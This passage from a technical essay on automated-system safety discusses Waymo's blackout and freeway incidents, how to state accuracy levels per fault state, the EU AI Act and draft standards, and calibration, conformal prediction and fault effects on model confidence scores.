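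The requests for confirmation caused the trouble. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that the cars wait until staff answer, which normally happens promptly. The first traffic lights went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

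Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help, or almost two per car. Waymo points out that this figure includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so people had to retrieve it in at most 63 cases.

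The dark traffic signals were a disturbance, which Waymo's cars mostly handled. The fault came later, when the remote assistance service the cars relied on began to respond late. Cars that were uncertain stopped and requested help, as designed, but then had to wait until a person answered. Waymo describes no time limit after which a waiting car would do something else, such as pull over.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a service can work for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose 50 members of staff each handle one request a minute. At 40 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after an hour a new request joins a queue of 600 and waits 12 minutes. A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal this delay, which appears only when hundreds of cars send requests at once, as they do in a power cut.

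The emergency line had the same weakness. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, recorded that Waymo apologised at a city hearing and attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests, which had therefore also delayed people who might have moved the stranded cars.

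Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That diagnosis seems right, but the failure still counts against a claim of predictable behaviour. If a car can't finish its response without remote staff, the system that the claim describes includes those staff and the number on duty.

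Waymo's remedies fit this reading. It has added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes make a backlog less likely but don't limit how long a car waits if one forms for some other reason.

### The freeway closures

In San Francisco, cars stopped when they could have gone on, whereas on freeways in 2026 Waymo's cars drove into closed roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six such events in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction.

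Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. These problems need different repairs, because a car with the wrong priorities may recognise the closure and still not respond as specified. A list that pairs each hazard with one response is therefore incomplete until the developer also decides what the car does when two responses conflict.

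Another recall from the same spring is a clearer example of detection without the right response. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The cars would have passed a test that checked only whether they detected the water.

Going by Waymo's descriptions, these cases were all functional insufficiencies rather than broken parts, which limits what self-diagnosis can do. A car can check whether a camera is sending images, but if it misclassifies a closed lane as open, it detects no fault and so doesn't start a minimal risk manoeuvre.

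On 16 June, Waymo began installing software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. That month another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280, as ABC News reported in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

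On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, noting that the Route 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. It later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over two separate problems, one involving closed freeway lanes and the other a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

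The November incidents show that the response was still unreliable in a situation Waymo had known about for months, although the June update may have prevented other incidents. ABC News reports that, to return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Injury rates wouldn't be enough, because the state is asking what a car will do when it reaches a construction zone, and injury rates don't show that.

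## How an accuracy level is stated

A developer who has to show that a vehicle detects pedestrians or closed lanes must state how well it does so as a number. The most familiar measure is accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of a model's outputs that are right. A useless model can have high accuracy. If pedestrians appear in 1% of a shuttle's images, a detector that never reports one is right 99% of the time, but a shuttle that relied on it would never brake for a pedestrian.

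*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skin cancer app with a claimed "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as high.

An accuracy level is a required or measured value of a named metric under named conditions. Accuracy in the narrow sense is often a poor choice of metric because it combines two kinds of mistake with very different consequences.

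### Counting the two mistakes separately

Testers run an early version of the shuttle's detector on 10,000 images, counting the two cameras' simultaneous pictures as one image. A pedestrian appears in 100 of the images.

| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images with a pedestrian | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 images without one | 198 | 9,702 |

These four counts are enough to calculate all the usual metrics:

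| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of images with a pedestrian that the detector catches | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Miss rate | Share of images with a pedestrian that it misses | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| False alarm rate | Share of images without a pedestrian that set it off | 198 / 9,900 | 2% |
| Precision | Share of its alarms that are right | 95 / 293 | 32% |
| Accuracy | Share of all images that it gets right | 9,797 / 10,000 | 98% |

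By accuracy, this detector is slightly worse than the one that never fires.

A false alarm rate of 2% means a false alarm about every five seconds if the cameras deliver ten images a second. Some people also use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which here is 68%, so a document should give the calculation along with the name.

Precision depends heavily on where the detector is used. Outside a school, where pedestrians might appear in 20% of images, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 92%. The detector would be no better at detecting pedestrians, but it would raise fewer false alarms because fewer images would have no pedestrians in them.

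Developers often combine metrics into one score, which can hide the mistake that matters. The F1 score gives equal weight to precision and recall, and for this detector it is 0.48. A detector with the two values swapped would also score 0.48, though it would miss 68% of pedestrians and nearly always be right when it fired. AUROC, another popular metric, is the chance that the model gives a random image with a pedestrian a higher score than a random image without one. It covers every confidence threshold, whereas the shuttle runs at only one.

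### What a usable level names

For the shuttle with both cameras working, a complete statement of the level could look like this:

| Item | What the shuttle's level names |
|---|---|
| Metric | Miss rate, counted per pedestrian and not per image |
| Population | Everyone who enters the shuttle's path within 15 metres, in the mix of people found on the loop |
| Conditions | The loop, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h |
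| Data set | A numbered set of recordings from all four seasons, none of them used in training |
| Confidence threshold | A model score of 0.05 |
| State of the system | Both cameras working, no known fault |
| Margin of error | The miss rate is at most 1%, at 95% statistical confidence |

A change in the population can raise the miss rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose the shuttle misses 0.8% of people on foot and 4% of wheelchair users. If 2% of the people it encounters use wheelchairs, its overall miss rate is just under 0.9%. If a clinic opens and that share rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 1.4%, which is above the limit.

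The population also needs a boundary. In one 12-megapixel photograph from a study of aircraft detection, a helicopter covers a single pixel. Whether missing it counts as a mistake depends on whether the accuracy level includes a maximum distance or a minimum size.

The data set matters because similar images can end up in both the training data and the test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that when a data set includes several pictures of the same patient, it may be better to split it by patient than by picture. The shuttle films each pedestrian dozens of times within a few seconds. If half of those images go into training and half into the test, the test partly measures whether the model has memorized details such as a particular coat.

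The margin of error is the difference between the error rate testers observed and the limit they can claim. If a system missed exactly 1% of pedestrians in a test, the testers can't claim a limit of 1%, because they may have been lucky. The limit must be higher, and how much higher depends on the size of the test.

### One row for each fault state

The shuttle needs an accuracy level for each state it can be in. The developer also sets a limit on needless stops, because a shuttle that braked all the time would never fail to stop for a person.

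| State | Speed | Pedestrians missed, at most | Needless stops, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Up to 20 km/h | 1% | 1 in 10 hours |
| Left lens blocked | 10 km/h | 3% | 1 in 5 hours |
| Right lens blocked | 10 km/h | 3% | 1 in 5 hours |
| One lens blocked, shuttle still slowing | Falling from 20 to 10 km/h | No limit, but the state lasts at most 1.7 seconds | No limit |
| Both lenses blocked | Stops within 2 seconds | No limit, because the shuttle can't detect anyone | Not applicable |
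| Frozen or late images | Not yet decided | No level | No level |

All the percentages and stop limits apply on the loop in daylight, with a confidence threshold of 0.05 and at 95% statistical confidence.

The two lenses have separate rows because an average could hide a poor result for one of them. If pedestrians mostly step off the pavement on the right, the shuttle might miss 1% of them with the left lens blocked and 5% with the right one blocked. In a test that mixed the two cases equally, the shuttle would miss 3% and pass.

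The fourth row covers the gap between the two miss rates. Its 1.7 seconds are the half-second allowed for the reaction plus 1.2 seconds of braking at 2.4 m/s², the limit for standing passengers. This period is too short to affect a yearly average much, so the developer limits its length instead. The last row lists faults that nobody has tested, which is more useful to a reader than omitting them.

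### Deriving the level from a risk target

The 1% and 3% have to come from somewhere. In a sound design they come from a target for the whole shuttle, and the developer works downwards from there. With invented figures, the steps are:

1. The developer sets the target: no more than 20 failures to brake for a pedestrian in 100,000 hours of driving.
2. Detection gets 12 of the 20. The other 8 are for the brakes, the speed controller and everything else.
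3. Recordings from the loop show that someone depends on the shuttle braking about once in 100 hours, or 1,000 times in 100,000 hours.
4. Detection may therefore miss 12 people in 1,000, an average of 1.2% over all states.
5. With limits of 1% for a healthy shuttle and 3% for one with a blocked lens, the average stays within 1.2% only if the shuttle spends no more than a tenth of its hours with a blocked lens.

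The fifth step makes lens cleaning part of the accuracy claim, because a shuttle can meet every limit in the table and still miss the target if it runs too often with a muddy lens.

A reviewer can dispute part of every step. The third step is probably the weakest here, because people behave differently around a shuttle once they trust it to stop, and the number who depend on its brakes could easily double.

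One more step converts the limit per pedestrian into a limit per image, which is what model developers usually measure. To avoid stopping at every false alarm, the shuttle could brake only if at least two of three successive images reach the confidence threshold. It then misses a person when the detector fails in two or three of the images. If the detector misses a share p of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of this is:

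Probability of missing the person = 3p² − 2p³

For this to stay at or below 1%, p can be at most about 5.9%. The early detector, with p at 5%, would miss 0.7% of pedestrians and pass.

### When errors come in runs

The conversion, like Pai's derivation for "No Entry" signs, fails if the misses are not independent. The detector might miss about 5% of images because it misses 1% of the images of most people, but 80% of the images of the one person in twenty who wears grey in front of a grey wall. The average miss rate per image is unchanged, but the shuttle now misses 4.5% of pedestrians, over six times what the formula predicts, and nearly all of the pedestrians it misses are wearing grey.

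More images don't solve this. If the shuttle used 11 images and required 6 detections, the formula would predict fewer than one missed person in 100,000. The actual miss rate would rise slightly, to 4.9%, because the extra images show the same grey coat.

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, explain when to expect each pattern. Some errors are isolated quirks of the model that changing a single pixel might correct. The next image differs by more than a pixel, so the model is no more likely than usual to get it wrong. Other errors occur where the training data were sparse or the task is harder, and after one of these the model is more likely to get the next image wrong too.

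False alarms also repeat across consecutive images. In one of Cima and colleagues' examples, a network consistently detected traffic cones as helicopters. Checking several images in a row would not remove that alarm, because the cone is in all of them.

Developers can test for independence by comparing the number of people missed in several successive images with the number the formula predicts. If the two numbers differ, developers should measure the miss rate per pedestrian directly instead of using the conversion.

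### A detector for other aircraft

Cima and colleagues worked on a joint project of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. Their example is a Daedalean system that detects other aircraft with a camera on a plane's nose. Software cuts each 12-megapixel picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network searches each tile, draws a box around anything it finds, and gives each box a category, such as helicopter or drone, and a model score. Conventional software then links the boxes from successive pictures into tracks, which go to the pilot or to a flight computer.

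An error rate needs a unit, because a rate per tile differs from a rate per picture. Covering one picture of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels takes at least 54 tiles. If the network raised a false alarm in one tile per thousand, and the alarms were independent, about 5% of pictures would contain at least one false alarm.

Cima and colleagues state the operating conditions in numbers. The system works from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, in weather clear enough to fly by sight, and at least 300 feet above the ground. The aircraft may bank by up to 60 degrees and pitch by up to 30. They also recommend limits on properties of the picture, such as brightness and contrast, because these directly affect what the network can detect. A limit is still needed when dark pictures are brightened, because a brightened picture may still contain less information than one taken in good light.

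The accuracy guarantee has this form:

Average error in operation < error measured in development + ε

Here ε is an allowance for inputs that the developers never tested, and it shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. The guarantee holds only on average, and only for inputs from the stated conditions. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to also check the averages for separate parts of the operating conditions, because the system can perform poorly in one part even when the overall average is good.

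To find out how much error is tolerable, they rated what happens when the system stops working, from "minor" to "catastrophic":

| What happens | A pilot uses the output as advice | A computer flies the aircraft on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails and reports it, with no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| The system fails and reports it, with an aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
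| The system fails silently, with no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| The system fails silently, with an aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The same failure can be minor or hazardous depending on who uses the output, so no single error rate makes a network good enough. The ratings for pilots also depend on pilots staying as watchful as they would be without the system. If they come to rely on it, a silent failure should be rated more severe than "major".

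EASA and Daedalean removed the next steps from the public version as confidential. These include the fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole. Readers can therefore see the ratings but not how a permitted error rate is calculated from them. That is understandable for a commercial product, but it leaves other developers few worked examples to learn from.

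### Article 15 of the AI Act

Road vehicles and aircraft largely follow their own approval rules in the EU. For most other AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as many medical devices, the general rule on accuracy is the AI Act's *Article 15*, which will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It has three requirements that matter here:

- The system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life.
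- The instructions for use must declare its accuracy levels and the metrics behind them.
- The system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in itself or its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this.

Article 15 of the AI Act sets no numerical accuracy level. Recital 74, part of the explanatory text before the articles, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, the European Commission has told the standards bodies that "accuracy" here means a system's capability to perform its task, not the narrower statistical metric of the same name.

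Article 15 covers accuracy and faults in separate paragraphs and does not explicitly connect them. A developer has to declare accuracy levels and make the system resilient, but no sentence requires a separate accuracy level for each fault. In the instructions for a medical scanner, the developer could give its recall with every sensor working and mention a backup mode without giving that mode's accuracy. An authority might well find such instructions inadequate, but it would have to base its argument on the word "appropriate".

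### What the draft standards add

The AI Act leaves technical detail to European standards. These are voluntary, but once the EU has officially listed one, authorities presume that a developer who follows it meets the matching legal requirement. The standard for Article 15 was to be prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". Comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry by the Serbian standards body (ISS). The standard was to contain general requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular ones.

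The standards bodies have since reorganised the series, and prEN 18229-2 now covers transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gives the standard's title in July as "Transparency". The German entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has the old title above a summary about transparency. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5. DIN dates the start of both projects to 4 August 2026 and lists no draft for Part 4.

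This can mislead developers, because a non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for evaluating accuracy, and that standard now covers something else. Part 4 is unlikely to supply numbers either, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as "not specific to any particular sector".

An international draft standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is further along. It sets out statistical methods for testing how robust neural networks are to disturbed inputs (ISO/IEC, 2025). The vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed the standard as under development afterwards.

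The draft's most useful rule is that developers must set each threshold (here a pass mark for a test, not a model score) before they run the assessment, and justify it in writing. Otherwise they could measure a 4% miss rate with a blocked lens and then decide that 4% is acceptable. They must also test disturbances one at a time where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. For the shuttle, these would be mud alone, low sun alone, and mud with low sun.

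One method compares performance under normal and disturbed conditions and sets a limit on the drop. ISO/IEC also describe test data in pairs that differ only in the disturbance, for example the same street scene with and without mud on the lens. Comparing results within each pair shows how much of the drop is due to the mud.

But a limit on the drop is not enough by itself. The detector that never fires performs equally badly with clean and muddy lenses, so it counts as perfectly robust by this method. The shuttle's table avoids the problem by giving an absolute limit in every row.

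The draft leaves the size of each limit to the developer, who must base it on the task, the context of use and existing good practice.

### Who should choose the numbers

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object that this leaves value judgements to the company selling the system. They identify four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and where to set the pass mark. Each choice affects who bears the risk, but neither the AI Act nor existing standards settle these choices. In most cases, providers may also assess their own compliance.

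The shuttle shows how a technical choice can contain such a judgement. Over the same period, detector A misses 10 pedestrians and makes 1,000 needless stops, while detector B misses 5 and makes 4,000. Needless stops can also cause harm, since a standing passenger may fall. A developer will prefer B if they count one missed pedestrian as worse than 600 needless stops, and A if they count it as less bad than that. No test can establish the right figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such figure already assumes that a death can be weighed against efficiency, which some people reject.

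The case for leaving the choice with developers is mainly practical. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that this flexibility can be seen as essential for a law that covers so many uses and technology that changes so fast. A single required accuracy level for skin cancer apps and exam-marking software would make no sense, and a number written into law could be out of date within a year or two. Schnurr also acknowledges that the flexibility creates uncertainty for developers and inconsistency between them. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, and companies including Amazon and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its views.

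As a compromise, Schnurr proposes a general minimum under which an AI system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task or the conventional technical system commonly used for it, whichever is more accurate. The comparison should also include other AI systems that already do the task well, provided their accuracy is well established and not exceptional. A less accurate system could still be allowed if its provider proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks.

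This gives the shuttle's developer a target for the first row of the table, because researchers can measure how often human drivers overlook pedestrians. It is less helpful for the rows below. We would expect a driver with mud across half the windscreen to stop and wipe it off, so there is no obvious human miss rate to compare with the 3%.

There is also a stronger case for letting developers choose the numbers than for letting them choose how to report them. The right miss rate differs between a shuttle and a skin cancer app, but a regulator could require both developers to give separate figures for misses and false alarms in each fault state, and a written reason for each limit. Developers would still choose the values, and the people exposed to the risk could see them.

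## How a confidence threshold is set, and what faults do to it

Every limit in the shuttle's accuracy table is based on a confidence threshold of 0.05. If the developer lowered the threshold, the shuttle would miss fewer people but make more unnecessary stops. To choose the threshold well, the developer has to know what a score of 0.05 means, and a fault can change that meaning even if the threshold stays the same.

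### Where a model score comes from

The last step of the shuttle's network produces a raw number z, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A fixed formula then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw output of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and −2.94 gives 0.05. Models that choose among several labels use a related formula, softmax. It raises e to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the scores add up to 1.

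Training raises scores on images with people in them and lowers scores on the rest. So a higher score usually means that a person is more likely to be present, but the formula doesn't ensure that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) gives an example from models that search images for objects a user describes in words. The same object may score 0.78 under one description and 0.15 under another, and these can't both be the probability that it is there.

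### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 30% of the images it scores at 0.3 contain a pedestrian. The usual measure of how far a model is from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the images into bins by score and compares two numbers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |average score in bin b − share of images in bin b with a pedestrian|

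Here n_b is the number of images in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose the tester picks 1,000 images with more pedestrians than usual:

| Scores in the bin | Images | Average score | Share with a pedestrian | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 900 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

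The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.025. It is small despite the gap in the middle bin, where half of the images contain a person but the average score is 0.30. The ECE also depends on how the tester chooses the bins. Merging the upper two would lower it to 0.017 for the same model and images.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, either. In this test, 89 of the 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, so a model that gave every image a score of 0.089 would have an ECE of zero. The shuttle would never leave the depot, though, and the scores wouldn't distinguish images with pedestrians from those without.

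### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that someone is in the way, c_FP the cost of a needless stop (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a missed pedestrian (a false negative). Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP, because it is a mistake only if nobody is there. Driving on has an expected cost of p · c_FN. Braking is at least as good when (1 − p) · c_FP ≤ p · c_FN, which rearranges to:

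Brake when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The shuttle's developer gave a needless stop a weight of 1 and a missed pedestrian a weight of 19, which gives a threshold of 1/20, or 0.05. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the same rule to a camera that detects road users. The user sets how many false alarms to accept for each avoided miss, and that number alone determines the threshold.

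Counting a missed pedestrian as only 19 times as bad as a needless stop undervalues a person's safety. A developer who counted it as 600 times as bad would have to make the vehicle brake whenever the model's confidence that a person is present reached about 0.0017. The best argument for using 19 is that the rule applies to a single image, and someone missed in one image usually appears in the next, a tenth of a second later, which gives the model another chance to detect them. This argument is weak for a man in a grey coat whom the model misses in every image.

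The rule also works only if p is an accurate probability. If images scored at 0.03 contain a person 12% of the time, the scores are too low, and the shuttle drives on when braking would be the better choice. Taylor and colleagues found this kind of error in a second model they had trained to turn the detector's outputs into probabilities. Its ECE was about 0.001 on images from the same collection as its training data, but on photographs taken in real fog, detections it rated at about 9% were correct 17% of the time.

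### Answering only some of the cases

A threshold can also determine whether a model answers. In selective prediction, the model answers if its score is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a person or another system. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions from the mechanics who maintain the shuttles:

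| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |

Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives a curve, and the developer picks a point on it. Raising the threshold improves accuracy on the accepted cases only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. This ranking of answers is separate from calibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a model by dividing its raw outputs by a constant, greatly reduced the calibration error but did not bring the model closer to the best possible selection of cases.

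The shuttle can't use selective prediction in quite this way, because if it keeps driving while a person looks at the image, it is in effect treating the road as clear. The nearest equivalent is to slow down whenever the score is in doubt.

### Conformal prediction

The cost rule depends on calibrated scores. Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold without them. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, describe its usual form, split conformal prediction, which has four steps:

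1. Choose a tolerated error rate α, and set aside n labelled examples that the model was not trained on.
2. For each example, calculate the misfit of the true label, which is 1 minus the model's score for that label.
3. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new input, list every label whose misfit is no larger than the cutoff.

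The list then contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 examples and an α of 5%, for instance, the cutoff is at position 95. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the cutoff is high enough to include the true label. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces long lists.

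For the shuttle, the developer could take 99 images of different pedestrians and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The shuttle would then miss a new pedestrian's image at most 5% of the time. To lower that limit to 1%, the developer would set the threshold at the lowest of the 99 scores.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs and over possible sets of examples. In one test by Octadion and colleagues, the lists contained the true label for about 90% of all images, but for only 66% of the images of one kind of audio equipment. A threshold that is right for pedestrians in general could be just as unreliable for wheelchair users.

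There is also no limit on false alarms. Taylor and colleagues applied a related method, conformal risk control, to the share of objects that a detector misses. It picks the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · (miss rate on the n examples) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 images and an α of 20%, the measured miss rate can be at most 19.2%. The thresholds kept the miss rate within 20% on night-time images, but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

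The guarantee depends on the examples and the new input being exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the developer filmed the 99 pedestrians through clean lenses and the next one appears through a muddy lens, the images are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies.

### What a smeared lens does to the score

Suppose a man is standing in the road and, with a clean camera, the model gives him a score of 0.30, six times the threshold. A thin smear on the camera then reduces the contrast between his coat and the road. The raw output falls from −0.85 to −3.48, the score falls below the threshold to 0.03, and the shuttle drives on. Nothing raises an alarm, because the model gives scores like 0.03 to thousands of images of empty road every hour.

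Checks on the camera's connection wouldn't detect degraded images. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out that a camera can stay connected, synchronised and calibrated while it delivers such images, and the software still receives data in the expected form.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) followed this process in a detector of small drones. As the fog thickened, contrast fell until detections dropped below the threshold and disappeared. The boxes the detector still drew fitted the drones about as well as in clear air, so checking only those would have missed the problem. About a third of the total loss in performance came with the lightest fog. If lens dirt behaves similarly, the shuttle's fault model leaves out the range where the score changes fastest, because it covers only a fully blocked lens.

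Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, found the same pattern with pedestrians. At a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7, most detections in poor-quality images were correct, but the detector missed a larger share of the people than it did in better images.

### Calibration and coverage on damaged data

A fault can worsen a model's calibration even when the model still ranks cases well. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image models on corrupted images. On photographs of skin lesions, two models still separated the classes well, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.113 and 0.094. On chest X-rays, the rise never exceeded 0.038. A developer who monitored only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem on the skin images.

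Octadion and colleagues show what happens to conformal prediction. They set the cutoff on clean photographs of everyday objects and then applied it to corrupted ones, with severity on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Corruption | Severity | List contains the true label | List is empty | List has only wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
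| Fog | 3 | 62.9% | 14.3% | 22.8% |
| Fog | 5 | 36.0% | 26.4% | 37.6% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 5 | 22.9% | 49.7% | 27.4% |
| Elastic distortion | 5 | 26.4% | 16.4% | 57.2% |
| Low contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

An empty list is a useful warning because it means no label fits well enough. Severe loss of contrast usually produced an empty list. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture, mostly produced lists that looked normal but were wrong.

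Some variants of conformal prediction include an allowance for damaged data. In a similar experiment with 1,000 clean images for calibration, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that these variants had higher coverage than the standard method, which fell below its 90% target throughout. But the developer has to choose the size of the allowance in advance. Severe enough damage exceeds it, and a larger allowance makes the lists longer.

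Selective prediction fails in a similar way. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examined a system that was meant to answer only requests within its scope. When 30% of requests were out of scope, its accuracy on the requests it accepted fell to 75% under the old threshold. Correcting for the new mix raised this to 94%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. The effect was worse when the right answers changed but the inputs looked the same. At a severity of 10%, recalibrating on fresh labels left the system answering no requests.

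Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, asked whether a threshold set in one condition holds in another. Their system detects cars with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and rejects detections that are too uncertain. They chose a threshold in clear weather to keep wrong detections below 10% of those accepted. The measured share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty scores separate correct detections from wrong ones, was slightly higher in rain, at 0.856 compared with 0.844. The share of wrong detections still rose because rain produced more of them before any were rejected.

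These figures were calculated as if every frame were independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too few recordings to show whether any threshold broke its limit in a new condition. Their result is therefore a good reason to test thresholds in rain, but only weak evidence about the size of rain's effect.

### Wrong with a high score

Dirt and fog mostly lower confidence scores, but a fault inside the computer can raise them. *DeepLaser* (2018), an early paper on attacking neural networks with lasers, works through a case in which one flipped bit changes a raw output to 622.08. Softmax raises e to the power of each raw output, so if the others are below 10, the affected label gets a score of practically 1 and would pass any threshold.

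More recent work on language models examines the text they produce. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) flipped bits in the cache where a server keeps intermediate results shared by many requests. Some flips made the model repeat itself endlessly, which a simple check can catch. Others left a fluent answer with a small change, such as "Oxygen" in place of "Helium" in a list of example atoms.

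A follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), found that the harm fell on questions the model already sometimes got wrong when asked repeatedly without a fault. Developers can find those questions in advance by sampling several answers to each. This shows which answers a fault is likely to damage, but not when a fault has occurred.

A model's confidence score can also stay high when its input is wrong. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, asked ten models questions about an object or event, such as a barking dog, presented in video, sound and text at once. They then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. With two replaced, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while the average probability it gave its chosen answer fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. With an average of 98.5%, at most 15% of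 the answers can have scored below 0.90. Since 29.5% were wrong, at least 14% of all answers were wrong but scored 0.90 or more.

With all three replaced, human annotators judged that declining to answer was right in about 98% of cases. No model declined in more than 82% of cases, and two declined in fewer than a quarter. Google has since released newer models, which may do better. Asking the models to reason step by step made their scores less informative, and for six of the eight models with scores, the scores stayed close to 100% however much material was false.

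### What language models state about their confidence

Many commercial services don't reveal these internal probabilities, so developers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may not match the internal probability.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 90% and is wrong scores 0.81 on that question, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% every time scores 0.1875 on average.

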